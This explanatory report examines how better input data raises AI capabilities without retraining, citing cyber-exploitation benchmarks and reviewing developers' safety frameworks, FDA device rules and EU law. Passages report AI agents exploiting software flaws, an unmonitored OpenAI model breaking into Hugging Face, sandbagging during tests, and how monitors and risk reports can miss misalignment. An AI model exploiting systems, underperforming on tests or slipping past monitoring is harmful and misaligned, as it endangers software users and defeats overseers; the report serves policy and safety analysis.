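*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 known flaws in websites and other software. The agent exploited 13 of the flaws (87%) when given their public descriptions, but only one (7%) without them.

The gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the percentages are imprecise. The researchers kept only flaws in open-source software that they could reproduce, so the 15 flaws were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true rates could be anywhere from 60% to 98% with descriptions and from 0.2% to 32% without them.

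The 87% figure also includes every flaw that the agent exploited at least once in five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time on average. The agent could search the web, where it might have found more information than the description gave. Four of the flaws predated GPT-4's training cutoff, although the agent also exploited 9 of the 11 newer ones. OpenAI asked Fang and colleagues not to publish the instructions they gave the agent, so they released them only on request, which makes the result harder to check.

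The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But without descriptions of the flaws, GPT-4 identified the right one in 5 of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five, so the descriptions must have helped it exploit flaws as well as find them.

Fang and colleagues also gave the descriptions to GPT-3.5 and eight open models, none of which exploited any of the flaws. Their curves would have been flat at zero, at least up to that level of information. A developer who measured such a curve in 2023 and assumed it would hold for GPT-4 would have badly underestimated the danger of a public description.

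### Newer models need less help

CyberGym scores have risen quickly. In the original experiments, GPT-5 had the best result with descriptions, 22.0% on the 300-task subset. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% on the full set in Anthropic's own test, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). In August, the security company TrendAI (2026) listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%. *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026) reports that TrendAI's own system reached 97%, nearly four percentage points above the previous leader.

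TrendAI attributes its lead to the software around the model, and about 30% of its successful inputs did not involve a language model. Better elicitation can therefore raise the whole curve without new weights or data. A developer who tests a model with simpler software than attackers use will place every point on the curve too low.

Scores this high leave little room to measure the effect of an error trace or a patch. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, adds that inconsistencies in some tasks limit the scores agents can achieve in practice, so the difference between 90% and 95% may mean little. The company recommends moving to tests in which agents must find and repair unknown flaws.

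*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on two versions of a task. In one, the agent receives an input that crashes the program, along with the error trace, and must repair the flaw. In the other, it receives only the code and must find, trigger and repair a flaw. The table shows how often agents succeeded with a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task.

| Model | With crash evidence | Code alone, any flaw | Code alone, the known flaw |
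|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 58.5% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |

With the code alone, each developer's newer model did about two to three times as well as its older one. The crash evidence still helped the newer models, but less. It multiplied the odds of success by about 20 for Opus 4.5 and 9 for Opus 4.6, by 12 and 6 for the older and newer Gemini models, and by 5 and 3.5 for the older and newer GPT models. These comparisons are approximate because the newer models attempted 920 tasks and the older ones 615.

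The last column shows that even GPT-5.4 found and repaired the known flaw in only 22.2% of cases. Its other successes involved different flaws in the same software. The middle column is a better guide to the risk from an attacker who needs only one way in, since that attacker may not care which flaw it is. CyberGym's level 0 score probably understates that risk because it counts only the known flaw.

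The spending limit also explains part of the gap between the two versions. Without the $10 cap, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 62.6% of tasks with the code alone and 85.8% with the crash evidence, which halves the gap. Extra computing time can therefore make up for some of the missing information.

Later models also do well without descriptions. On 5 November, a model called Wonder scored highest on Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0%. The score covers both triggering flaws, which the models must do without a description, and repairing them.

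These tests differ too much to compare all the models directly, but together they suggest that better information helps models of intermediate ability most. GPT-3.5 could not use a description of the flaw, GPT-4 depended on one, and the strongest models of 2026 often succeed without one. Publishing more information would add less to what the strongest models can do, but they are already more dangerous without it.

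Developers also can't easily predict when the next model will need less help. Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend. Developers therefore need to measure a new curve for each model.

### Who gets the information first

The same information also helps people repair software. Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of flaws when it had the crash evidence, so a detailed report from whoever finds a flaw can save the developers much of the work. Shi and colleagues warn that a small share of the repairs stopped the crash without correcting the underlying mistake, so someone should review the model's repairs before release.

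Information can even help defenders more than attackers. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of them but exploited only 32.5%, and Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Three agents that the researchers built showed no such advantage, repairing 45% to 60% and exploiting 40% to 67.5%. The advantage may therefore depend on the agent.

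A patch protects users only after they install it. Researchers usually report a new flaw privately, which gives the developers a head start. Wang and colleagues reported 34 previously unknown flaws this way, all found by agents during their project, and promised to withhold the crashing inputs until a patch was ready or 90 days had passed. During that time, the developers have at least level 2 information, while an attacker who has not found the flaw independently has only the code. Attackers can have level 3 information the same day an open-source project publishes the patch.

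Suppose half of the unprotected computers install a patch every ten days. An attacker who needs ten days to turn the patch into a working attack will find 50% of the computers still exposed. If an AI system cuts that time to one day, 93% are exposed. If users also speed up, so that half of the unprotected computers install the patch each day, the figure returns to 50%.

Attackers studied patches long before language models existed. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that human experts take about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. A skilled attacker with a single valuable target may gain little from an AI system. The system helps more when the attacker lacks those skills or wants to work through hundreds of patches before users install them.

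Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (September 2026) that opportunistic attackers were still using flaws that had been public for years, and that attacks on previously unknown flaws had not yet increased. Keeping new information secret would not help against attacks on the old flaws, because their descriptions and often their patches are already public. The remaining protection is to install the patches or take the vulnerable software offline.

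## When AI developers test a model again

A software project can publish a patch the day after an AI developer finishes testing a model. Attackers then have information that the model lacked during the test. Whether the developer repeats the test depends largely on its safety framework, a published policy on how it tests models for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards it adds.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Under these policies, developers test mainly when there is a new model. Some of the policies' wording could also cover a new data source, depending on who supplies the data.

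### What prompts a new assessment

The latest version of Anthropic's framework is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and Google DeepMind's is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Rijo (2026) summarises Google's framework in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* is older, from February 2025, and Meta may have revised its approach since.

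| Framework | Date | What prompts a new assessment | Would a new data source alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A report every 3–6 months; release of a "significantly more capable" model; a much riskier model in internal use | Not before the next report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | New frontier models; much more capable agents; a "significant change in the deployment conditions" | Possibly, if OpenAI connects it |
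| OpenAI, Governance | 28 May 2026 | Changed capabilities; "use or integrations" that materially increase risk; a serious incident; a check every six months | Possibly, if OpenAI connects it |
| Google, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | New models; scheduled assessments | Probably not |
| Meta | February 2025 | New frontier models | Probably not |

Anthropic's reports cover every model it offers to the public, so the company reconsiders an unchanged model at least twice a year. Each report must include any considerations material to the analysis, and better data could be one of them. But Anthropic does not promise to repeat its tests because better data is available.

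One of Anthropic's thresholds applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have some ability to act independently and deceive. Connecting a capable model to more of a company's records could therefore move it over the threshold without further training.

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives three examples of a significant change in deployment: letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. A live satellite feed built into ChatGPT might count as a new feature. But if a customer buys the same feed and sends the images to the model, OpenAI's deployment stays the same.

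The Governance Framework has a broader rule for models covered by EU law, under which OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The six-month check is weaker, because OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. An unchanged model with better input data could be exempt if "capabilities" means what the model can do by itself. The broader rule would still apply, but OpenAI would first have to notice the new data.

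OpenAI may soon change its Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was doing so because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another model, Astra, had approached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra meets that threshold "with the right tools and access", so whether it meets the threshold depends partly on what people connect to it.

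Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Adding a data source to a finished model involves no training run, so the requirement would not apply.

Google treats versions of a model as the same model if their basic capabilities come from the same original training run, according to Rijo. A new data source therefore doesn't create a new model to assess. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below its capability thresholds, to warn that a model may reach a capability threshold before the next scheduled assessment. Better data could push a model past an alert threshold, but Google's tests would reveal this only if they included that data.

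Under its 2025 framework, Meta starts with possible catastrophes and assesses whether a model would make them achievable. Evaluators give the model tools that an attacker could currently use. These tools could include data sources available on the day of the test, but not those that appear later.

### Elicitation and safety margins

A test shows only what a model does with the help it receives. Evaluators therefore try to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model.

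Good elicitation takes time. In a self-review from October 2024, included in its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its tests had left out basic methods, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had made the models look much weaker than they were. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

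Users keep finding better methods after a test ends, so a developer can leave a safety margin by adding safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how large these later improvements could be. They measured each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to improve the model as much. The gain was more than 5 for most of the methods they surveyed and more than 20 for some. They based these estimates on published results and ran no experiments of their own.

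Suppose a model's test score rises by 5 points each time training compute doubles, and the danger begins at 50 points. A gain equivalent to five times the training compute adds about 12 points, so a developer that wants to allow for one should add safeguards at 38. Allowing for a gain equivalent to twenty times the compute means adding them at 28.

METR measured such gains directly in *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024). After OpenAI trained GPT-4 further, an agent using it scored 26 percentage points higher, about the same gain as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's improvements to the agent's tools and instructions added 8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger gain required new weights, so it is poor evidence of how much better a fixed model can perform.

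The testing rules in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a buffer of six times the training compute, but Anthropic conceded in its 2024 self-review that it could not predict such buffers with confidence. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) then called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of improvements in elicitation. The six-month rule could apply to a model whose weights had not changed. In 2026, Anthropic replaced this system with regular risk reports.

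### Whether the margin covers better data

A margin based on better tools may be large enough to cover some improvements in data. Error traces and patches raised GPT-4.1's score on CyberGym, the test of software flaws. We can express such gains as increases in training compute if we assume that the score doubles with every fourfold increase in compute. The short description of each flaw, which raised the score from 3.5% to 9.4%, would then have the same effect as using about 7 times the training compute. All the information together, which raised the score to 17.1%, would have the same effect as using about 24 times the training compute.

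On that assumption, a sixfold margin would not even cover the description, and a twentyfold margin would cover the description but not the full set. The real figures could be quite different, because nobody has measured how GPT-4.1's score would change with more training. But the example suggests that ordinary public information can match the larger gains that Davidson and colleagues found.

No amount of training compute can substitute for some data. More training on old text cannot reveal where a missile launcher is this morning or which patient an unpublished hospital record describes. Without such facts, a larger model can only make better guesses. A margin measured in training compute therefore can't account for them, however wide the developer makes it.

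Improvements in data are also harder for a developer to anticipate than improvements in tools. A developer can build better tools itself, study those its customers build, and estimate how quickly they improve. It usually has no control over satellite launches, leaked databases or the publication of research, and may not hear of them. Such events can also improve the available data suddenly, as Iran's purchase of the TEE-01B satellite did. An estimate based on six months of average progress would have been a poor guide to that change.

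### Testing with the best available inputs

Developers can avoid much of this problem by giving the model better data during the test. If evaluators supply the patch, the result already shows what the model can do once the patch is published. In an open-book test, evaluators can also supply a research paper that the developer left out of training. The developer then chooses safeguards for a model with that information, even if most users don't have it yet.

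Many improvements in data are easy to foresee. Developers know that most reported software flaws will eventually have patches and that genealogy databases can grow. Evaluators can also create inputs that attackers don't have yet. Van Etten, for example, used photographs from aircraft as a stand-in for sharper satellite images.

Evaluators still need to test more than one level of input detail, because a fixed model does not always perform best with the most detailed input. Testing with only the richest data can also hide how much the model contributes. In Ko and colleagues' Netflix test, GPT-5 had a large advantage over the classical matcher only when the attacker knew just two ratings. A developer that tested only with eight ratings would correctly find that subscribers were easy to identify, but would miss the case where its model made the most difference.

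Choosing the "best inputs an attacker could plausibly get" also requires a judgement about the attacker. A government may have its own satellites, while a criminal may have only public records. If the developer assumes that every attacker has a government's data, it may impose safeguards that mostly burden legitimate users. If it assumes that attackers have only public records, one leak could make the test obsolete. The developer can address this by stating which data it assumed and what result it would expect if that assumption were wrong.

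### What the tests can still miss

Testing with better inputs covers only the improvements that someone has thought of. For example, a test designed in 2006 around birth dates and postcodes would have found little danger in Netflix's film ratings.

Even for known inputs, a failed test does not prove that the model lacks the capability. If the model fails all 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. More failed test attempts would lower this 1% limit, but only for the tasks, tools and data tested. A model may also perform worse during a test than in ordinary use, which OpenAI calls sandbagging.

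In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. That policy leaves a margin for mistakes in testing, but not necessarily for what a model could do with new data.

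A later test is also of limited use if the developer has released the weights. A company that runs its own model can add safeguards when new data makes the model more dangerous, but a developer that has released the weights cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. A developer that plans to release weights therefore has to consider data that may become available years later.

Most systems that work better with sharper images or larger databases fall outside the frameworks. Google's framework covers models whose general capabilities "near or exceed those of other Google models", according to Rijo. An aircraft detector, a face matcher or a program that compares DNA doesn't fit that description. MizarVision, which labelled American bases in satellite images, is not among the twelve developers in METR's comparison.

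The frameworks also concentrate on disasters. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Identifying one anonymous writer falls far below that level, even if the consequences for the writer are serious. Helping an attacker find mobile nuclear launchers could contribute to far more deaths, but OpenAI's detailed levels of weapons risk are about helping people create biological and chemical threats. An unchanged model could therefore trigger new tests when it gets better information about software flaws, but none when it gets better information about people or places.

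### Outside assessments

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

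These scores cover whole frameworks, so they do not measure how well each company responds to new data. But Stelling and colleagues argue that companies may need to update their safeguards when outside threats change, even if a model's capabilities stay the same. They give better scaffolds and new methods of attack as examples, and the same reasoning applies to better data.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without a defined limit, outsiders cannot work out how much the data can improve before the risk is too high. The researchers also criticised vague phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". OpenAI's newer framework is similarly vague. Under it, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it believes a model's risks have changed, but does not commit to doing so.

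The low scores call for some caution because SaferAI used a standard that its own staff had helped develop and assessed written commitments, which may differ from what companies do in practice. Anthropic and Google have also revised their frameworks since the assessment.

In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR thought this conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

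METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The review did not examine what happens when a model gets better data. Its reasoning is still relevant, because confidence based on a model's limitations lasts only as long as those limitations do. A conclusion that a model cannot do something may hold until the next model if the model lacks a skill, but one new document could overturn it if the model only lacks information. A risk report that separated these cases would show readers which conclusions depend on the data.

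### Remedies and their costs

A developer could start with a register of the data sources connected to each model. The register would list what each source covers, how recent and detailed it is, who can use it and which version the evaluators last tested. OpenAI already documents foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. It could add specific assumptions about data, such as that a model's users cannot search a particular collection of pathogen research.

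The register's main burden would be staff time, but it could also create a confidentiality problem, since a hospital or bank may not want to tell an AI company which databases it uses. The developer could ask for broad categories instead of names, but it would then miss some important changes. No register would cover a document that a user finds and pastes into the model's input, so someone would also have to follow outside developments such as major leaks and new satellite services.

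A developer could test a model again when the number of records doubles, the time between images halves or a collection gains a new kind of information, such as patches. Testing after every new document would be wasteful. Results at several levels of information would show which of these changes matter most, so the developer could adjust the triggers for retesting.

Automated tests are cheap enough to rerun regularly. By Wang and colleagues' cost estimate, running CyberGym's 300-task subset every week would cost about $31,000 a year for a similarly priced model. Measuring uplift would cost more, because the developer would also have to test what people could do with the new data but without the model.

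Trials with people are too slow for a database that changes every week. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, took eight weeks and 153 participants. Anthropic's experience in 2024 suggests that frequent deadlines can also lower the quality of the tests. A sensible compromise would be to run automated tests after each large change and begin a slower study only if the scores jump. The lighter tests in OpenAI's framework could serve as the automated tests if the company made them mandatory.

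Monitoring how people use a model can catch changes that aren't in any register, because it covers what users send and what the model does with it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring after launch and action against accounts, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as a safeguard. Monitoring can be expensive. OpenAI's new system checks every token the model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, which adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin.

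People must then check the alerts. Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its monitor catches 99% of those but also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day to find 99 real cases. If each alert took five minutes to check, the company would need about 100 people working eight-hour days. It could reduce the false alarms by raising the monitor's threshold, but it would then miss more of the dangerous conversations.

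Monitoring also fails if a company switches it off for models it considers harmless. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that uses an old test to decide which models to monitor could make the same mistake after the data improves. Stored conversations also create a privacy risk, since a leak would give attackers a large new source of auxiliary data. Short retention periods reduce that risk but make it harder to investigate misuse that emerges slowly.

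Developers cannot monitor a model that people run on their own computers, or make its users report which data they connect to it, so the most useful time to act is before release. Evaluators can test the model with better data than attackers have today, and the developer can keep the weights private if the tests show that the model is too dangerous. Keeping them private would also deprive legitimate users of the model, including hospitals and researchers who need to run it themselves because their data is too sensitive to send to an AI company.

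## Laws that respond to changed data

An AI company can usually rewrite its own safety framework, but some laws also apply when data changes. American rules for medical devices treat a new source of images as a change to the product, even if the software stays the same. European data protection law can start to cover a set of records when someone else publishes data that helps identify the people in them. The EU AI Act covers AI systems more broadly, but it is less clear how it applies to better input data.

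### New scanners and unchanged software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally reviews moderate- and high-risk medical devices before companies can sell them, and software that diagnoses disease counts as a device. By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A manufacturer that later makes a significant change generally has to apply again.

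In 2019 the agency published a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. Until then, it had typically authorised only "locked" algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. A fixed diagnostic model normally fits this description.

The paper divided changes to AI software into changes in performance, inputs and intended use. Its examples of input changes included making a program work with CT scanners from additional manufacturers and adding blood-oxygen readings to a program that had detected an irregular heartbeat from heart rate alone. The software's manufacturer may be able to add support for a scanner without retraining the model, but a model that has never received oxygen readings would probably need retraining to use them. The paper noted that the groups overlap, since a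 new input can change performance.

The FDA proposed approving some changes in advance. A manufacturer would describe the changes it expected to make and how it would test them, and the agency would review this plan with the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. FDA staff stressed in a January 2025 webinar that plans are optional.

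Under the December 2024 version of the guidance, a plan can cover new makes, models or versions of an imaging system. In the FDA's hypothetical example, software analyses photographs of skin lesions, and the manufacturer has tested it with one camera. The plan allows phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, provided the software still performs well enough. Two new phones pass, so the manufacturer only has to document the change and update the label. Adding a thermographic camera, which records heat, is not in the plan and requires a new application. So does a version for patients to use themselves, even though it analyses the same kind of photograph.

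### Testing a sharper scanner

Suppose a company sells a model that marks possible tumours in CT scans, and its customers start buying a sharper scanner from another manufacturer. The company leaves the weights unchanged, checks whether its plan covers the new scanner, and then runs the tests the plan prescribes.

| Result for 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have tumours | Old scanner | New scanner |
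|---|---|---|
| Tumours found | 90 | 94 |
| Share of healthy patients wrongly flagged | 8% | 15% |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 792 | 1,485 |

In this invented example, the sharper images help the model find four more tumours, but 693 more healthy patients face follow-up tests. A plan that set a target only for tumours found would allow the change. In its guidance, the FDA therefore tells manufacturers to consider how they will check that a gain on one measure does not cause an unacceptable loss on another. If the model misses its targets and the plan has no way to fix the problem, the company must record the failure and not add the new scanner.

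For a fixed model, the performance test is a more important safeguard than a minimum specification for the images, which would not detect this problem because the new scanner exceeds it. Van Etten's car detector also did somewhat worse on images sharper than those it was trained on.

If the plan does not cover the scanner, the company has to judge whether adding it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, the company needs to submit a new application. According to the FDA, if a company departs from its plan, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded, and the agency could seize it or seek a court order.

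These rules work best when the manufacturer has a reason to notice the new input. A company that wants to sell its AI software to hospitals with a new scanner will test that scanner so it can advertise compatibility. It has less reason to notice when a hospital updates the software on an existing scanner, although the update may change every image. The guidance covers new versions of imaging equipment, but the manufacturer may not know about the update, and the hospital may not know that it matters.

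Monitoring devices while they are in use could reveal such changes. The FDA published draft guidance on this in January 2025, but MedTech Dive (2026) reported in April that the agency was still working on the final version. In October the FDA listed AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Congress has also told the agency to assess whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after hospitals start using them. Some groups say it does, and others think its existing powers are enough.

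According to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional body for regulatory specialists, an EU hospital that significantly changes a device outside the manufacturer's plan takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. The chapter's example involves training the model further. A hospital that only sends new images to an unchanged model has a better argument that it has not changed the device.

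Device rules also mainly concern whether a diagnosis is safe and effective for the patient. They are not designed to detect when a sharper head scan makes the patient easier for face recognition software to identify, as happened with the newer PET scanners.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a fresh assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification". The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Regulators have therefore had no chance to enforce it against a company that changed only its data.

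Suppose a company sells a high-risk system that ranks job applicants by their CVs. It later connects the system to a database of applicants' social media posts but does not change the model's weights. This looks like a substantial modification because the company has altered the system, the posts could change who gets an interview, and the original assessment probably did not consider them.

Suppose instead that the system used that database from the start, and the supplier later doubles the number of posts it holds on each person. The rankings might change just as much, but the company has altered nothing. It would be harder to call this a modification of the system, especially if the original assessment assumed the database would grow.

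EU rules for medical devices have the same weakness. RAPS explains that a manufacturer must decide whether a new software release differs significantly from the old one and, if so, reassess it before putting it on the market. A supplier can improve the data without a new release, so nothing prompts the manufacturer to make that decision.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different parts of the Act, and a Code of Practice sets out how their developers can comply. The code's safety and security chapter lists a model's capabilities, such as the ability to automate AI research, among the sources of systemic risk, as Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*. A developer that treats capability as fixed in the weights may conclude that new data has changed nothing. OpenAI's Governance Framework also covers new uses and integrations that raise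 the risk, but OpenAI can respond only to those it knows about.

A developer can also connect a model to better data before releasing it, for example by letting it search the company's unpublished research. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, long enough for such data to change a great deal. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Several provisions may cover them, including those on putting a system into service and on output used in the EU, but the Act also has exceptions for scientific research and for testing before a product reaches the market. California's Senate Bill 53 is clearer, since it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

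### When records stop being anonymous

European data protection law applies to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. To decide whether a person is identifiable, an organisation has to consider all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the factors include the cost, the time required, the technology available when the organisation processes the data, and technological developments. Data is anonymous, and so outside the law, only if the risk of identification is insignificant or non-existent.

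Whether records legally count as identifiable can change while the records stay the same. For example, a laboratory might hold DNA from a research participant whose name it does not know. As genealogy databases grow, tracing the participant through relatives becomes cheaper, and cost is one of the factors in the legal test.

Better models can have the same effect. If an investigator needs five hours at $40 an hour to identify the person behind an online account, trying 10,000 accounts costs $2 million. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues reported for their agent, the same number of attempts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. Posts whose writers were once too expensive to identify in bulk might now be personal data, although not every search would succeed.

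### EDPS v SRB

In September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on whether the same records can be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The case began after a Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español, failed in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It then passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, meaning Deloitte did not receive the information needed to link them to the people who wrote them.

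Several of the people affected complained that the SRB had not told them it would share their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, decided that Deloitte had received personal data and that the SRB should have told the complainants. A lower court, the General Court, annulled this decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. The European Commission supported the SRB in the appeal, while the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, supported the EDPS (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

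According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not need to analyse the content or purpose of each comment. The court also found that whether pseudonymised data is personal can depend on the case and on who holds the data, because pseudonyms may effectively prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB itself knew when it collected the comments, so it did not matter whether Deloitte could identify them. The court set aside the General Court's judgment and sent the case back.

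As the law firm A&O Shearman points out, the court's second finding rejected the position of the EDPS and the board that pseudonymised data is always personal. The case concerned a regulation for EU institutions. But another firm, Baker Botts, expects the same reasoning to apply under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers companies, because EU law requires the two to be interpreted consistently.

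Lawyers differ on how broadly the ruling applies. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen concludes that one dataset may be personal for one party and not for another. Baker Botts is more cautious and advises that organisations may treat pseudonymised data as non-personal only if nobody in the chain of processing has reasonably likely means of linking it to individuals. The blog's reading is closer to the court's wording, but the stricter advice is safer for a company that might later share the data.

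Under the ruling, auxiliary data helps determine which duties apply. Suppose a consulting firm holds 1,000 coded comments and cannot identify who wrote them. A year later, 200 of the commenters post the same comments on a public website under their own names. The firm could now match these with a simple text search, so its copies of those 200 comments have probably become personal data, even though nobody has altered them and the firm may not know the website exists. The agency that collected the comments had to inform all 1,000 people from the start, so the new website does not affect that duty.

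Leaked data is a harder case. Baker Botts describes a person as identifiable if an organisation can "lawfully and practically" obtain the missing identifiers. If hackers published the key to the codes, a law-abiding firm could argue that the comments were still anonymous in its hands because it would never use stolen data. A criminal who obtained the comments would be willing to use the key. The legal test could then fail to protect some of the records that are easiest to misuse, unless regulators also consider what outsiders are likely to do.

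The test also does not show when the answer will change, so an organisation has to follow new databases, leaks and methods itself. Differential privacy avoids much of this uncertainty, but it is of little use for sharing individual records.

### Who must notice and who pays

The three laws place responsibility on different organisations.

| | FDA device rules | EU AI Act | EU data protection law |
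|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers new duties | An input change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A substantial modification of a high-risk system | A person becomes identifiable by reasonably likely means |
| Who must notice | The manufacturer | Mainly the company that supplies the system | Each organisation that holds the data |
| If a third party improves the data | Duties may apply, but the manufacturer may not find out | Unclear if nobody alters the system | Duties can begin without any action by the holder |

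Data protection law deals with third-party data most directly, because it requires an organisation that holds data to consider information held by others. This requirement can impose costs on an organisation when outside information changes, even if the organisation did nothing to cause the change. A small hospital may have to reassess its research records because a genealogy company has gained a million customers. The genealogy company has its own duties to those customers, but the requirement does not make it pay for the hospital's review.

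A device manufacturer has more control over its costs because it can choose which scanners to support, but those costs can still be high. Suppose the model finds 90% of tumours with the old scanner, and the company wants to show that the new one is at most five percentage points worse. If the scanners are equally good, the company needs about 280 patients with tumours for an 80% chance of showing this. At one tumour per 100 patients, finding them through ordinary screening would take about 28,000 scans. The company can reduce this number by using stored scans or recruiting patients with known tumours, but it still has to collect images from the new scanner.

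These laws give people who use better data maliciously little reason to report it. Someone who connects a model to stolen records wants to avoid attention, unlike a manufacturer seeking approval for a new scanner. American satellite licences handle this problem better in one respect, because they let the government restrict the supplier of the images without finding every user.

### Approving changes in advance

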